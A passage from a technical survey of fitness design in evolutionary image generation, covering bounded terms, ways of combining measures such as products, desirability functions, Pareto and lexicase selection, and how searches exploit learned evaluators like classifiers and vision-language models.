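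The tents may not be the reason the complexity runs didn't end in noise. The runs on file size had no bound and didn't end in noise either, probably because the drawing grammar makes noise hard to reach. Only a comparison of the complexity formula with and without its limits could show what the tents contributed, and the six sets of runs don't include that comparison.

The tents did not prevent most of the complexity runs from losing colour. The number of contrasting colours rose in the early generations and then tended to fall, and most runs converged on images in black, white or very few colours. Because the complexity measure uses greyscale, a tent can change how much the formula rewards stark contrast but cannot make it respond to colour. Colour returned when the researchers combined the measure with the count of contrasting colours.

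### A floor inside the colour-gradient measure

Bounding a term has worked most clearly for the bell-curve measure, which comes from *Evolutionary Image Synthesis Using a Model of Aesthetics* (Ross, Ralph and Zong, 2006). The measure builds on Ralph's analysis of hundreds of works of fine art.

The calculation starts with blocks of two by two pixels and compares the colours across both diagonals. For the red values r it computes

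|∇r|² = ((r(i,j) − r(i+1,j+1))² + (r(i+1,j) − r(i,j+1))²) / d²

where d adjusts for the size of the image. It does the same for green and blue, adds the three results and takes the square root to get an overall gradient G. The viewer's presumed response to this gradient is R = log(G/2), where 2 stands for the smallest change a viewer can detect. Pixels without any change in colour drop out of the calculation.

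The program then finds the mean and spread of the responses, giving stronger responses more weight:

μ = ΣR² / ΣR

σ² = ΣR(R − μ)² / ΣR

Finally, it sorts the responses into a histogram with bins σ/100 wide and compares the share in each bin, pᵢ, with the share expected from a normal curve with the same mean and spread, qᵢ. Ross and colleagues measured the mismatch as 1000 Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). Machado and colleagues got better results with 1000 Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)², and set fitness to 1/(1 + mismatch).

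That final step is already a bound, because it scores how close an image's mismatch is to zero, and no image can score more than 1. The bound did not prevent the black squares that the original measure produced, because they scored well without exceeding any limit.

The formula helps to explain why such a simple image did so well. The white background and the inside of the square have no changes in colour, so only the outline counts. Nearly all the gradients along the outline are equal, so their spread is close to zero. The normal curve then narrows to a spike and the bins narrow with it, which makes the comparison meaningless.

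Machado and colleagues addressed this by preventing σ² from falling below 0.7. The normal curve then stays broad, however uniform the gradients are, and an image with only one kind of edge fits it badly. If all the responses fell into a single bin near the middle of the curve, where the curve predicts about 0.4 per cent of them, the mismatch would be about 995 and the fitness about 0.001. The floor on σ² makes the black square score badly, whereas a cap on the finished score could only have stopped rewarding it.

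The researchers report that the floor had a "profound impact", and the highest-scoring images now tended to use a large palette. The new mismatch formula also improved the pictures, so their quality was not due to the floor alone.

Ross and colleagues had already encountered a similar problem with a different encoding. They generated images from mathematical expressions, and each of their main experiments consisted of five runs with a population of 1,000 over 50 generations. When they selected on the bell curve alone, the images fitted it extremely well but were "bland and boring" because they used a narrow range of colours. Without a colour term, their results also clustered at a low mean and a low spread. The same tendency appeared with both expressions and drawing grammars, so the measure is probably the cause.

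They dealt with it by adding targets for the mean and the standard deviation. The target for the standard deviation was 0.75, which is typical of paintings that fit the bell curve well; photographs have values of 1.2 or more. They also compared each image's colours with those of a chosen picture, such as a Monet seascape. The floor of 0.7 is close to the 0.75 target, but the two may not be directly comparable, because both papers write σ² while calling it the standard deviation.

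A floor excludes images whose gradients are too uniform, but it gives no guidance on which colours would look good. The comparison with the Monet provides a palette that a painter had already chosen. Even so, Ross and colleagues estimated that only about 10 per cent of their results were visually interesting when the settings were well tuned.

### Targets that worthless images can meet

The fractal-dimension and lacunarity runs failed even though their target values came from images that Machado and colleagues liked. Fractal dimension describes how the detail in a shape grows as one examines it more closely. It is 1 for a smooth line and 2 for a filled area. The program treated background-coloured pixels as black and all others as white, then estimated the dimension of the white shape by counting how many boxes of various sizes were needed to cover it.

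Other target values led to the same kind of simple drawing. The best images from runs on the other measures also came close to both targets, although those runs didn't reward doing so. The targets were evidently so easy to meet that they gave selection very little basis for preferring one image to another.

The closeness score made this worse for fractal dimension. With a target of 1.3, a smooth line scores 0.77 and a filled canvas scores 0.59, so a drawing can earn more than half the maximum without any fractal structure. A narrower bound would have spread the scores further apart, but it would not have lowered the scores of simple drawings whose estimated dimension happens to be 1.3.

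Measuring liked images shows what value they have. The search also relies on other images with that value being likely to be good, which the measurements don't show. For example, a designer might find that all her favourite photographs have an average brightness near the middle of the scale and set a target there, but a plain grey canvas would also meet that target.

A single target also fits poorly when the liked images differ. The 16 database images in the NEvAr paper had complexity values from 2.4 to 12.1. A tent that peaks halfway between those values, at about 7.3, would give the simplest and the most complex image only a third of the maximum score each. Letting the user change the target during a run, as *Partially Interactive Evolutionary Artists* did, eases this problem but brings back some of the human effort that the formula was supposed to save.

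### The four images again

Suppose the designer in the four-image example likes pictures with an entropy of about 6 bits. To bound the entropy term, the designer replaces H with a tent function that peaks at 6 bits, divided by 6 so that its maximum is 1. The symmetry term, S, stays the same. The table also shows a cap at 6 bits and a closeness score for comparison, and adds two images that use only 64 grey levels.

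| Image | H | S | Cap/6 + S | Closeness + S | Tent/6 + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Uniform noise | 8 | 0.665 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Mirrored noise | 8 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Ordinary picture | 6 | 0.8 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Faint noise, 64 neighbouring grey levels | 6 | 0.916 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Mirrored noise, 64 grey levels | 6 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

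Among the original four images, the picture ranks first under the tent, with a score of 1.8. Mirrored noise drops to 1.67 because its entropy of 8 bits is past the peak. The picture also ranks first under the closeness score, but not under the cap, because there mirrored noise still receives the full entropy reward and has perfect symmetry.

But noise that uses only 64 of the 256 grey levels, each equally often, has an entropy of log₂ 64, which is exactly 6 bits. If its right half mirrors its left, it scores 2.0, the highest possible. A search can reach this score from ordinary mirrored noise in small steps, because each change that lowers the entropy towards 6 bits raises the score. A set of 64 plain horizontal bands, running from black at the top to white at the bottom, also scores 2.0.

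The noise can score higher than the picture even without being mirrored. If its 64 grey levels are consecutive, two random pixels differ by only about 21 levels out of 255 on average. Opposite pixels are similar enough to raise S to 0.916, and this faint grey static scores 1.92.

The designer could also put a tent on symmetry, with its peak at the picture's value of 0.8. The picture would then score the maximum on both terms, for a total of 2.0, while mirrored noise with 64 grey levels would fall to 1.75. But unmirrored noise could still tie with the picture. With 64 grey levels it would have an entropy of 6 bits, and if those levels were spread over about 60 per cent of the brightness range, opposite pixels would differ by a fifth of the full range on average, giving a symmetry of 0.8. Noise and pictures differ most in how pixels relate to their neighbours, which neither term measures, so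 moving the targets cannot separate the two.

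## Should the terms be added, multiplied or kept apart?

The designer in the four-image example bounded the entropy term but still added it to the symmetry term. Adding lets a candidate make up for failing on one term by excelling on another, and multiplying makes that much harder. A search can also keep the terms apart instead of combining them into a single score, but this tends to preserve candidates that excel on one term and fail on the others. None of these methods can reject a worthless candidate that does well on every term.

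### What a strong term can make up for

The table compares three pictures: the earlier one, which has 6 units each of structure and colour; the shapeless one, which has 13 units of colour; and a third, which has a little structure.

| Picture | Structure | Colour | Sum | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Shapeless | 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
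| Poorly structured | 3 | 13 | 16 | 39 | 6.2 | 3 |

Multiplying the terms eliminates the shapeless picture, because its structure score is zero. But the product still ranks the poorly structured picture above the balanced one, because doubling the colour score makes up for halving the structure score, and here the colour score more than doubles.

Multiplying also removes the problem of units. Measuring file size in kilobytes instead of bytes shrinks every candidate's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Fixed weights don't change the ranking either, so a designer who wants one term to count for more has to raise it to a power. The ranking does depend on where each scale's zero is set. If the structure scale started at 10 instead of 0, the shapeless picture would score 10 × 13 = 130 and beat the balanced picture's 16 × 6 = 96. Terms that can go negative are worse, because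 two bad scores such as −3 and −4 multiply to 12.

The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n terms. It ranks candidates in the same order as the product, so a tournament picks the same winners with either. Its advantage is that it stays on the same scale as the terms, however many there are.

With the minimum, a candidate's fitness equals its lowest term, so improving any other term doesn't raise it. This is the strictest of the four rules, but it makes the terms' units matter again. The minimum of a bell-curve score and a file size, for example, would almost always be the bell-curve score, so file size would rarely affect selection.

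A hard constraint turns a term into a threshold. If the designer requires at least 4 units of structure, only the balanced picture survives. The other terms rank the candidates that pass, and structure above 4 does not improve a candidate's rank.

Multiplying terms can leave a search without guidance at the start. If a fitness function multiplies five terms, and each is independently zero for half of the random starting candidates, only about 3 per cent of candidates score above zero and the rest tie. Hard constraints cause the same problem when no starting candidate meets them. A common remedy is to rank the failing candidates by how far they fall short.

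### Desirability functions

Industrial statisticians combined bounds with multiplication long before anyone evolved pictures. Harrington proposed desirability functions in 1965, and Derringer and Suich published a more flexible version in 1980. They wanted to find settings for a manufacturing process that would meet several targets at once, such as the hardness and stretch of a rubber compound. Each measured response y gets a desirability d between 0 and 1. In Derringer and Suich's version, for a response with a target T and acceptable limits L and U,

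d = ((y − L) / (T − L))ˢ when y lies between L and T

d = ((U − y) / (U − T))ᵗ when y lies between T and U

and d is 0 outside the limits. The overall desirability is the geometric mean:

D = (d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ)^(1/n)

The exponents s and t control how strict the function is. A response halfway between L and T has a desirability of 0.25 if s is 2 and about 0.71 if s is 0.5. When L is 0, U is twice T and both exponents are 1, d is a tent function divided by its peak.

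The bounded entropy term in the four-image example has this form, and symmetry already runs from 0 to 1, so the designer can multiply the two terms.

| Image | Bounded entropy | Symmetry | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform noise | 0.67 | 0.665 | 0.44 |
| Mirrored noise | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary picture | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Mirrored noise, 64 grey levels | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

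The blank canvas drops to zero, but it was already last under the sum. The sum and the product rank these five images in the same order, so a tournament between any of them would have the same winner. Mirrored noise with 64 grey levels still comes first because it has the maximum on both terms. For the same reason, it would win if fitness were the minimum of the two terms, and it would pass any constraint that the designer could set on either term.

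A search by den Heijer shows the same strength and weakness with another formula. He multiplied entropy by a bell-shaped function of symmetry, exp(−(s − 0.8)² / 0.08), which peaks when 80 per cent of opposite pixels match. He chose 0.8 after trying several values and did not test it on viewers. A perfectly symmetrical image keeps only 61 per cent of its entropy score. The images he picked as representative looked symmetrical as a whole but less so up close. However, mirrored noise with a fifth of its pixel pairs randomly redrawn would score almost the maximum.

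Desirability functions suit industrial work partly because engineers usually adjust a few settings within a range they have tested, so they are unlikely to reach a degenerate solution comparable to mirrored noise. A search over images can produce pictures unlike any the designer considered.

### A product of logarithms

The most extensive test of multiplication in image evolution comes from Machado and colleagues. They used their drawing grammars and the fitness function

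F = log(1 + f₁) × log(1 + f₂) × …

to encourage images that do well on all the measures at once. They reported four combinations of their three most useful measures, with thirty runs for each.

| Measures multiplied | What rose during the runs | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Colours and complexity | Both, quickly at first and then steadily | Neat structures, mostly colourful |
| Colours and bell curve | Colours first, then mainly the bell curve | Colourful, without random-looking colouring |
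| Complexity and bell curve | Complexity first, then both slowly | Fewer colours than expected, with subtle changes |
| All three | Mainly colours and complexity | A weaker mixture of all three influences |

The first combination kept the structure seen in runs that used complexity alone and restored the colour those runs had lost. Combinations that included fractal dimension or lacunarity did not work, which fits the earlier finding that worthless drawings easily meet those targets.

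The three-measure runs show that multiplying the terms does not force them to improve together. Most of the gain in fitness came from colours and complexity, and the researchers thought that the bell-curve score would need much longer runs to improve noticeably. Yet the formula favoured that score, since doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the product by about 91 per cent, while doubling the number of colours from 64 to 128 raises the product by about 16 per cent. The bell-curve score probably lagged because crossover and mutation rarely produced candidates with a better one for selection to choose.

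The researchers judged the images by eye and didn't test a weighted sum for comparison, so their results don't show that multiplying the terms worked better than adding them would have.

### Pareto ranking

Every rule so far reduces the terms to one number. Pareto ranking keeps them separate and compares candidates only by dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the first table, the poorly structured picture dominates the shapeless one because it has as much colour and more structure. Neither dominates the balanced picture or is dominated by it. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front, and a person chooses among them after the run.

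The best-known algorithm of this kind is NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm, which Deb and colleagues published in 2002. One generation works as follows:

1. The program makes as many offspring as there are parents and pools the two groups.
2. It finds the candidates that nothing in the pool dominates and sets them aside as the first front. It repeats this with the remainder to get a second front, then a third, until it has sorted everyone.
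3. It fills the next generation front by front, until it reaches a front that no longer fits.
4. From that front it takes the candidates in the least crowded positions. For each measure, it sorts the front and finds the gap between a candidate's two neighbours, as a fraction of the front's whole range. The sum of these gaps is the crowding distance. Candidates at either end of a measure count as infinitely far from the rest.
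5. To choose a parent, it draws two candidates at random and takes the one from the better front. If both are in the same front, it takes the one with the larger crowding distance.

Ross and colleagues considered the weights in a sum arbitrary and a source of bias, so they used a simpler form of Pareto ranking to combine the bell curve with their targets for colour and for the mean and spread of the gradients. With this method, a candidate can stay on the front while missing one of its targets by a wide margin. One result fitted the curve well, came close to the target spread and had acceptable colours, but its mean response was 1.8 when the target was 3.75. They described such a mixture of strong and weak scores as typical of multi-objective search.

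Den Heijer ran NSGA-II ten times with entropy, contrast, and symmetry in three directions as separate measures. Contrast alone had earlier produced pictures with large black areas, and he thought entropy counteracted this because it favours a more even spread of brightness. The images he selected showed contrast and symmetry, and most were fairly lively. He also summarised earlier experiments with Eiben on pairs of measures, some of which worked very well while others were disappointing. He and Eiben concluded that Pareto methods suit automatic image evolution only if the measures cooperate, preferably by covering different aspects of an image.

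Conflict between measures isn't always harmful, though. When Ross and colleagues used the Union Jack as a colour target, its few flat colours conflicted with the bell curve, which needs a range of gradients. In one run, an image resolved the conflict with a smoke effect between two bands of colour. The researchers found that such conflicts often led to their most surprising images.

Neither study compared Pareto ranking with a weighted sum of the same measures. Pareto ranking also failed to keep noise out of the searches by Ekárt and colleagues, because noise scored highest or tied for highest on several of their measures.

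### Why the ends of the front survive

A candidate that has more colour than any other cannot be dominated, even if it has no structure. In a weighted sum, a bad enough structure score could still outweigh its colour score. NSGA-II also protects it by giving the ends of a front infinite crowding distance, a deliberate choice meant to show the whole range of possible trade-offs. A person can ignore one useless picture at the end of a front, but its copies and offspring could take over the population.

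The clearest evidence of this comes from genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, usually as trees of functions and inputs. The trees tend to grow without getting any better, which researchers call bloat. A natural remedy is to minimise program size as well as error. Rodriguez-Vazquez and Fleming (1999), in *Controlling Tree Size Growth in Genetic Programming*, found that treating size as a separate objective consistently worked better on a standard test problem than subtracting a size penalty from a single score. De Jong, Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Reducing Bloat and Promoting Diversity using Multi-Objective Methods*, added diversity as a further objective. Their programs stayed small, and their search found what they believed to be the smallest possible solutions to three parity problems, in which a program must determine whether its input contains an odd or even number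 of ones.

Without something to maintain diversity, the same approach can fail badly. In 2003 de Jong and Pollack reported populations that collapsed into the smallest possible programs, and *The Influence of Mutation on Population Dynamics in Multiobjective Genetic Programming* (Badran and Rockett, 2010) explains how this happens. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another. If it swaps a whole tree for a single leaf, one of the offspring has only one node. In a parity problem with six inputs, such a program can only repeat one input, which gives the right answer in half of the 64 cases. But no program can be smaller, so only another one-node program could dominate it. Exact copies don't dominate each other, so they all share the top rank and breed often, and crossover between two of them can only produce more one-node programs.

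Badran and Rockett tested this on the parity problem and four sets of real data, with 100 programs in each population. With crossover alone, the population always collapsed, sometimes within about ten generations. Adding mutation after every crossover prevented collapse in every run. The effective mutations were those that replaced a tree from its root, because they turn a one-node program into a larger one. When only some of the offspring were mutated, part of the population still collapsed.

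When the researchers banned trees below a minimum depth, the population collapsed to exactly that depth. A ban removes the current end of the front, and the smallest programs still allowed become the new end. Similarly, a designer who rejects blank images could find that the population collapses to nearly blank ones.

A standard diversity mechanism helped only partly. SPEA2, another Pareto algorithm, keeps an archive of good candidates and, once the archive is full, removes those that are too close to others. Without mutation, about half of the archive still consisted of one-node programs, and its 100 places typically held only about five different trees. Badran and Rockett attribute this to the archive filling with duplicates before the mechanism starts removing candidates, which leaves little diversity to preserve. They expected NSGA-II to have the same weakness.

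Liu and Virgolin (2022), in *Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, studied NSGA-II for finding formulas that fit data. Simple formulas took over most of the population early because their offspring were rarely more accurate than they were. Liu and Virgolin therefore tracked how often formulas of each complexity produced better offspring, and limited how many of each survived. On ten data sets, their version matched or beat seven other multi-objective methods in almost all comparisons.

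Newer systems still have this problem. *A Better Multi-Objective GP-GOMEA* (2025) describes an algorithm that divides its population into clusters with different objectives. The cluster with the smallest formulas filled with duplicates of size 1, which the algorithm kept trying to shrink. The researchers chose to mutate duplicates in every generation because a rule aimed only at formulas of size 1 would not help with other objectives.

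These remedies may transfer only partly to images. Mutation counteracted collapse in the tree populations because its random replacements were larger than one node. In an image system whose random genotypes mostly produce blank or noisy pictures, mutation would add more unwanted candidates. The image studies also use mutation much less often. Ross and colleagues applied it 10 per cent of the time, while Badran and Rockett still saw partial collapse at a rate of 75 per cent.

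### Lexicase selection

Pareto ranking becomes less useful as the number of measures grows. If the measures are independent, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two measures but 1 in 32 with six. Most candidates then end up in the first front, so their rank does little to distinguish them.

Lexicase selection works better with many measures because it considers them one at a time. To choose each parent, the program puts the measures in a new random order and keeps only the candidates that are best on the first. If several remain, it compares them on the second measure, and so on until one is left. If several are still tied after the last measure, it picks one of them at random. Epsilon-lexicase, a variant, also keeps candidates that score within a small tolerance of the best, since exact ties are rare when scores are not whole numbers.

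This gives specialists a good chance of becoming parents. With six measures and no tolerance, an image that alone has the highest entropy becomes the parent whenever entropy comes first, regardless of its other five scores. Entropy comes first one time in six on average.

*Crafting Generative Art through Genetic Improvement* used epsilon-lexicase selection to evolve programs that combine drawing techniques. The study had six measures: two for the difference between images, one for repeated genes, one for the variety of techniques, one for empty space (with a target of 70 per cent), and a trained classifier. The researchers tested different combinations of these measures, running each combination 15 times with 100 programs over 100 generations.

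One run selected for varied techniques and a good classifier score. Its first generation was diverse, but the images converged on drawings of trigonometric functions in similar colours. Using all six measures produced more variety, but individual techniques still spread widely, probably because the variety measure counts techniques within each program. A hundred programs could therefore all score well by using the same mixture.

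The measures' different ranges may also have affected selection. The researchers used a single tolerance of 0.85 and rescaled the measures to run from 0 to 1 only afterwards, to compare the results. If the program applied the tolerance as a plain difference between scores, it would treat nearly all candidates as tied on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and hardly any as tied on a measure that runs into the hundreds.

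### Diversity objectives and archives

A diversity objective rewards candidates for differing from the rest, so a population of near-copies no longer scores well. Sijben, Alderliesten and Bosman (2022) applied the idea to sets of models. Each candidate contained a fixed number of models, and the search optimised both their performance and the differences between them. The user could then choose from several good but distinct models.

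The designer still has to define what counts as different. Badran and Rockett point out that changing the units of one measure can change which candidates seem close together, even though the candidates are the same. Ross and colleagues avoided this by ranking the distances on each measure separately and averaging the ranks, which gives every measure equal influence.

Pixel-by-pixel difference is an especially poor measure of variety. Two unrelated patches of uniform noise differ by about 41 per cent of the brightness range (root mean square), yet a viewer could hardly tell them apart. Two plain canvases at 40 and 60 per cent grey differ by only 20 per cent. A term that rewards pixel differences can therefore favour noise. The drawing-program researchers had used such terms before and often got noisy, cluttered images, although they were also aiming for the look of corrupted pictures.

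An archive of varied high-scoring candidates protects diversity more directly. In MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, the designer chooses a few descriptive features, such as an image's brightness and number of colours, and divides their values into a grid. Each cell keeps the best-scoring candidate whose features fall within it. A blank image can occupy the cell for blank images but cannot replace a good picture in another cell, so one kind of degenerate solution cannot take over the archive.

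The archive still uses the same fitness function to decide which image wins each cell. If one of the features is entropy, the cells near 8 bits will probably fill with noise or plain gradients, since few other images have entropy that high. If the function also scores noise highest at 6 bits, noise will win those cells too. The archive can offer a wide choice of images, but a person, or more recently a vision-language model, still has to decide which are good.

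## What happens when a term is a trained model?

A learned evaluator is a trained model whose output is used as a fitness term or to select parents directly. It can respond to properties that entropy and symmetry miss, such as whether an image looks like a cat. But its scores are most reliable on images similar to its training data, and an evolutionary search can easily move away from those. Searches guided by learned evaluators have produced noise, meaningless patterns and dull pictures that received excellent scores. Several countermeasures make such results harder to produce, but none has reliably prevented them.

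### Why a limit on the score doesn't help

Many learned evaluators already have a bounded output. An image classifier, for example, computes a number zᵢ for each class it knows and turns these numbers into confidences with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The confidences lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If the only classes are cat and dog, the confidence in "cat" is a sigmoid of the difference between the two numbers. A typical cat photograph with a difference of 4 gets a confidence of 98.2 per cent. An image with more cat-like texture than any real cat might have a difference of 20 and a confidence of 99.9999998 per cent. The sigmoid shrinks the image's lead to less than two percentage points, but the image still beats the photograph in every tournament.

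A tent function would remove the advantage of such extreme values, but a worthless image can score well without them. Suppose an evaluator's score is an image's true quality plus an error, with quality and score both between 0 and 1. On images like those in the training data, the error might never exceed 0.05. Training did nothing to limit the error on very different images, so an image with a quality of 0 could have an error of 0.9 and a score of 0.9. A cap at 1 leaves that score unchanged, and a tent that peaks at 0.9 gives the image the highest possible value for the term. Both functions limit only the score's contribution to fitness, so the search can still raise the score by increasing the error instead of the quality.

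Softmax adds a further problem when the classifier has no class for "none of these". The confidences for cat and dog must add up to 1 even when the image shows neither animal.

### Early results

The best-known demonstration is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which evolved images to get high confidence from two classifiers. LeNet was trained on 60,000 examples to recognise handwritten digits, and a version of AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. The search used MAP-Elites with one cell per class, so a mutated image replaced the champion of every class in which it scored higher.

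| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixel values | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Pattern-producing network | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Pixel values | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | Pattern-producing network | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, but people could not recognise most of the results. Even the weakest combination in the table found images for 45 classes that scored at least 99 per cent, though the images looked like television static. The median score of 88.11 per cent was similar to the classifier's confidence on natural photographs.

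The smooth encoding, which helped to keep searches away from noise in earlier examples, fooled the photograph classifier far more often than pixel values did. Visitors to Picbreeder had bred recognisable objects with the same kind of network, so good pictures were possible, but the search needed only a few features that set a class apart to reach a high score. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Many images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly.

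Nguyen and colleagues suggested that this happens because a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. The region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that real photographs occupy. The classifier can therefore assign high confidence to an image that is far from the boundary but resembles nothing in the training data.

Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier in which people preferred evolved images to random ones only 49 per cent of the time. They evolved the inputs to an image generator, a network trained on 81,444 artworks to turn a list of 100 numbers into a picture. The fitness function was NIMA, a network that predicts aesthetic ratings. It was trained on more than 250,000 images rated by hobby photographers, so paintings may have been partly outside its training data.

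Each run had 15 images and lasted 25 generations. The score rose quickly and then levelled off, while the images became blurred and lost their clear shapes. For comparison, a second search from the same starting population used the average rating from five people as fitness. A separate group of 31 people compared ten images from each search with random images from the same generator, and preferred the human-guided images to the random ones 60 per cent of the time. With only ten pairs per search, a lopsided vote on one pair could shift the preference rate for either search by several percentage points, but there is no sign that the automatic search improved the pictures.

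### Vision-language models in place of people

Vision-language models, which accept both images and text, can now do the job of Picbreeder's visitors. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the website's breeding system and used such models to select the images. At the start of a session, a model receives 100 images from a shared archive and either picks one to develop or starts from random images. It then chooses parents from 15 images in each of 20 generations and publishes one result. Other instances of the model rate the published images from 1 to 5, and these ratings affect which images appear in later sessions. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and each setting was repeated with six random seeds.

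The AI Picbreeder experiment has no fitness formula, so it tests the evaluator by itself, without the effects of adding terms together. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary by Sakana AI, the company behind much of the work, describes the system as having no explicit definition of progress. However, the models were prompted to evolve images resembling "familiar real-world objects". Images of noise therefore fail at the stated task, even if they are appealing as abstract art.

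The choice of model made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite tended towards high-frequency noise (fine patterns that change rapidly from point to point), and two Qwen models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, collapsed into it completely. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the best results, and the researchers used it for their main experiments. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse and often returned to mushroom-like shapes, a problem of lost diversity more than of noise. Larger models seem to do better, but newer ones aren't necessarily an improvement, and later models may behave differently.

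Gemini 2.5 Pro also tended to fill its archive with dozens of minor variations on the same image. To counter this, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 short personality traits and added one at random to the prompt for each session. They measured the variety of subjects with a score called semantic coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a one-sentence caption for every image, and another model turned each caption into a point in space. The program chose 100 widely separated points and calculated the smallest radius at which spheres around them would contain all the captions. A larger radius means more varied captions. Visual coverage applies the same calculation to the images.

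| Archive | Semantic coverage | Visual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.692 | 0.612 |
| Model without personas | 0.696 | 0.614 |
| Model with 1,000 personas | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Human visitors | 0.730 | 0.681 |

With 1,000 personas, semantic coverage slightly exceeded the human figure, though the difference is well within the standard error of 0.013. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the images in these archives were uninterpretable patterns, mostly grey, which were almost absent in the other settings. These patterns can raise semantic coverage because an image without a clear subject can receive almost any caption, and the measure counts varied captions as variety. The same model selected the images and wrote the captions, so the same errors may affect both selection and the measure.

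Earle and colleagues compare the patterns to adversarial images, which exploit a model's errors. They suspect that sessions with different personas shaped the same images one after another until the images satisfied several preferences at once. Captioning one image many times would help test this, because an image that fits many preferences should get very different captions. They leave that test to future work.

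Some of the patterns may have a simpler cause. Of the 40 sample traits that the researchers published, one favours images that look like magnetic tape errors, another video feedback and a third bad television reception. A model following one of these traits could correctly choose a noisy image. Random drift is a less likely explanation, since archives built by random choices had few such patterns. Personas weren't the only setting that mattered, since images tended to become busier and sometimes noisy when the model could see more of its previous choices.

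### A good ranking that misses the best designs

A learned evaluator can agree well with a person overall and still be a poor guide to the best images. In *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, Krol and McCormack worked with an artist whose program makes abstract line drawings from 17 adjustable parameters. The artist compared 1,500 pairs from a set of 100 drawings, and a rating system designed for competitive games turned the choices into a ranking. The researchers then had Qwen3-VL-8B compare all 4,950 possible pairs. This model is of the same family and size as one that collapsed into noise on the Picbreeder task.

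The model's ranking and the artist's had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 means identical order. The best of four older complexity measures reached 0.43. But the two rankings had no drawings in common in their top fives. Based on the overlap scores for longer lists, they shared about one drawing in their top tens and nine in their top twenties. Two random rankings of 100 drawings would also share one drawing in their top tens on average, so the model did no better than chance at identifying the artist's top ten.

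An evaluator can have a high correlation and still do this poorly at the top of the ranking. A judge who split 100 drawings correctly into a better half and a worse half, but ordered each half at random, would get an average correlation of 0.75 without being able to recognise the best drawing in the better half. The benchmark favoured this kind of success because it mixed selected drawings with randomly generated ones, many of them messy. The artist's own order is also uncertain near the top, since each drawing took part in only about 30 comparisons. Even so, an evolutionary search needs an evaluator that can tell good candidates from slightly better ones, because weak candidates soon disappear from the population.

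The artist also used the model to evolve new drawings. This produced some that could be useful, but after several generations the drawings often became too dark and dense. Specific instructions to avoid dense designs, such as a prompt that images consisting mostly of dark blobs must rank lower, did not fully solve this. The program draws lines, so it cannot easily produce pixel noise, and the overfilled drawings may be the nearest equivalent it can produce.

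Comparing each drawing with many others reduces the effect of occasional errors, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias toward dense drawings, which would skew every comparison the same way.

The artist also tried a cheaper evaluator, CLIP-IQA, which is based on CLIP, a model trained to give similar numerical descriptions to images and texts that belong together. CLIP-IQA measures how closely an image matches two opposite phrases, such as "good design" and "bad design", and uses softmax to convert the result into a score between 0 and 1. Its correlation with the artist's ranking was almost the same, at 0.79. But it gave one poor design 0.86 and a good one 0.84, both within the permitted range. It also responded weakly to instructions, and asking for insect-like forms produced nothing that looked like an insect.

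### Aesthetic scores in diffusion models

Recent studies also search inside diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with noise and removing it in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. In *Evolutionary Optimization Trumps Adam Optimization on Embedding Space Exploration*, Pereira Neto, Correia and Machado (2025) evolved the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside one such model. Their fitness function was a weighted sum of a predicted aesthetic score and a score for how well the image matched the original prompt. They used 36 prompts and ran each search for 100 generations of 20 images.

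| Weights (aesthetic, match) | Aesthetic score | Change | Match score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 5.75 | | 0.278 | |
| 1, 0 | 8.01 | +39.3% | 0.231 | −17.0% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 7.00 | +21.7% | 0.374 | +34.5% |
| 0, 1 | 5.76 | +0.2% | 0.395 | +42.1% |

Selecting for aesthetics alone made the images match their prompts less well. When aesthetics and prompt match had equal weights, both scores rose, so the second term prevented the search from sacrificing the match. No people rated the images, so the study cannot show whether the higher scores reflected better pictures or how many high-scoring images looked bad. The researchers describe the images from the aesthetics-only runs as having more colour, lighting and detail. They mention a risk that the search could exploit the scores on complex and abstract prompts, but they report no cases.

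The scores warrant caution. The aesthetic predictor has a nominal scale from 1 to 10, but its calculation doesn't enforce those limits, and the researchers report a maximum of 15 from their own trials. Capping scores at 10 would keep them in range but wouldn't show whether an image deserved a 10. The predictor and the match score are both based on CLIP, so an image that exploits an error in CLIP could raise both. Average fitness was still rising when the runs ended, so longer runs could have moved further from the original images.

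### Changing the image before scoring it

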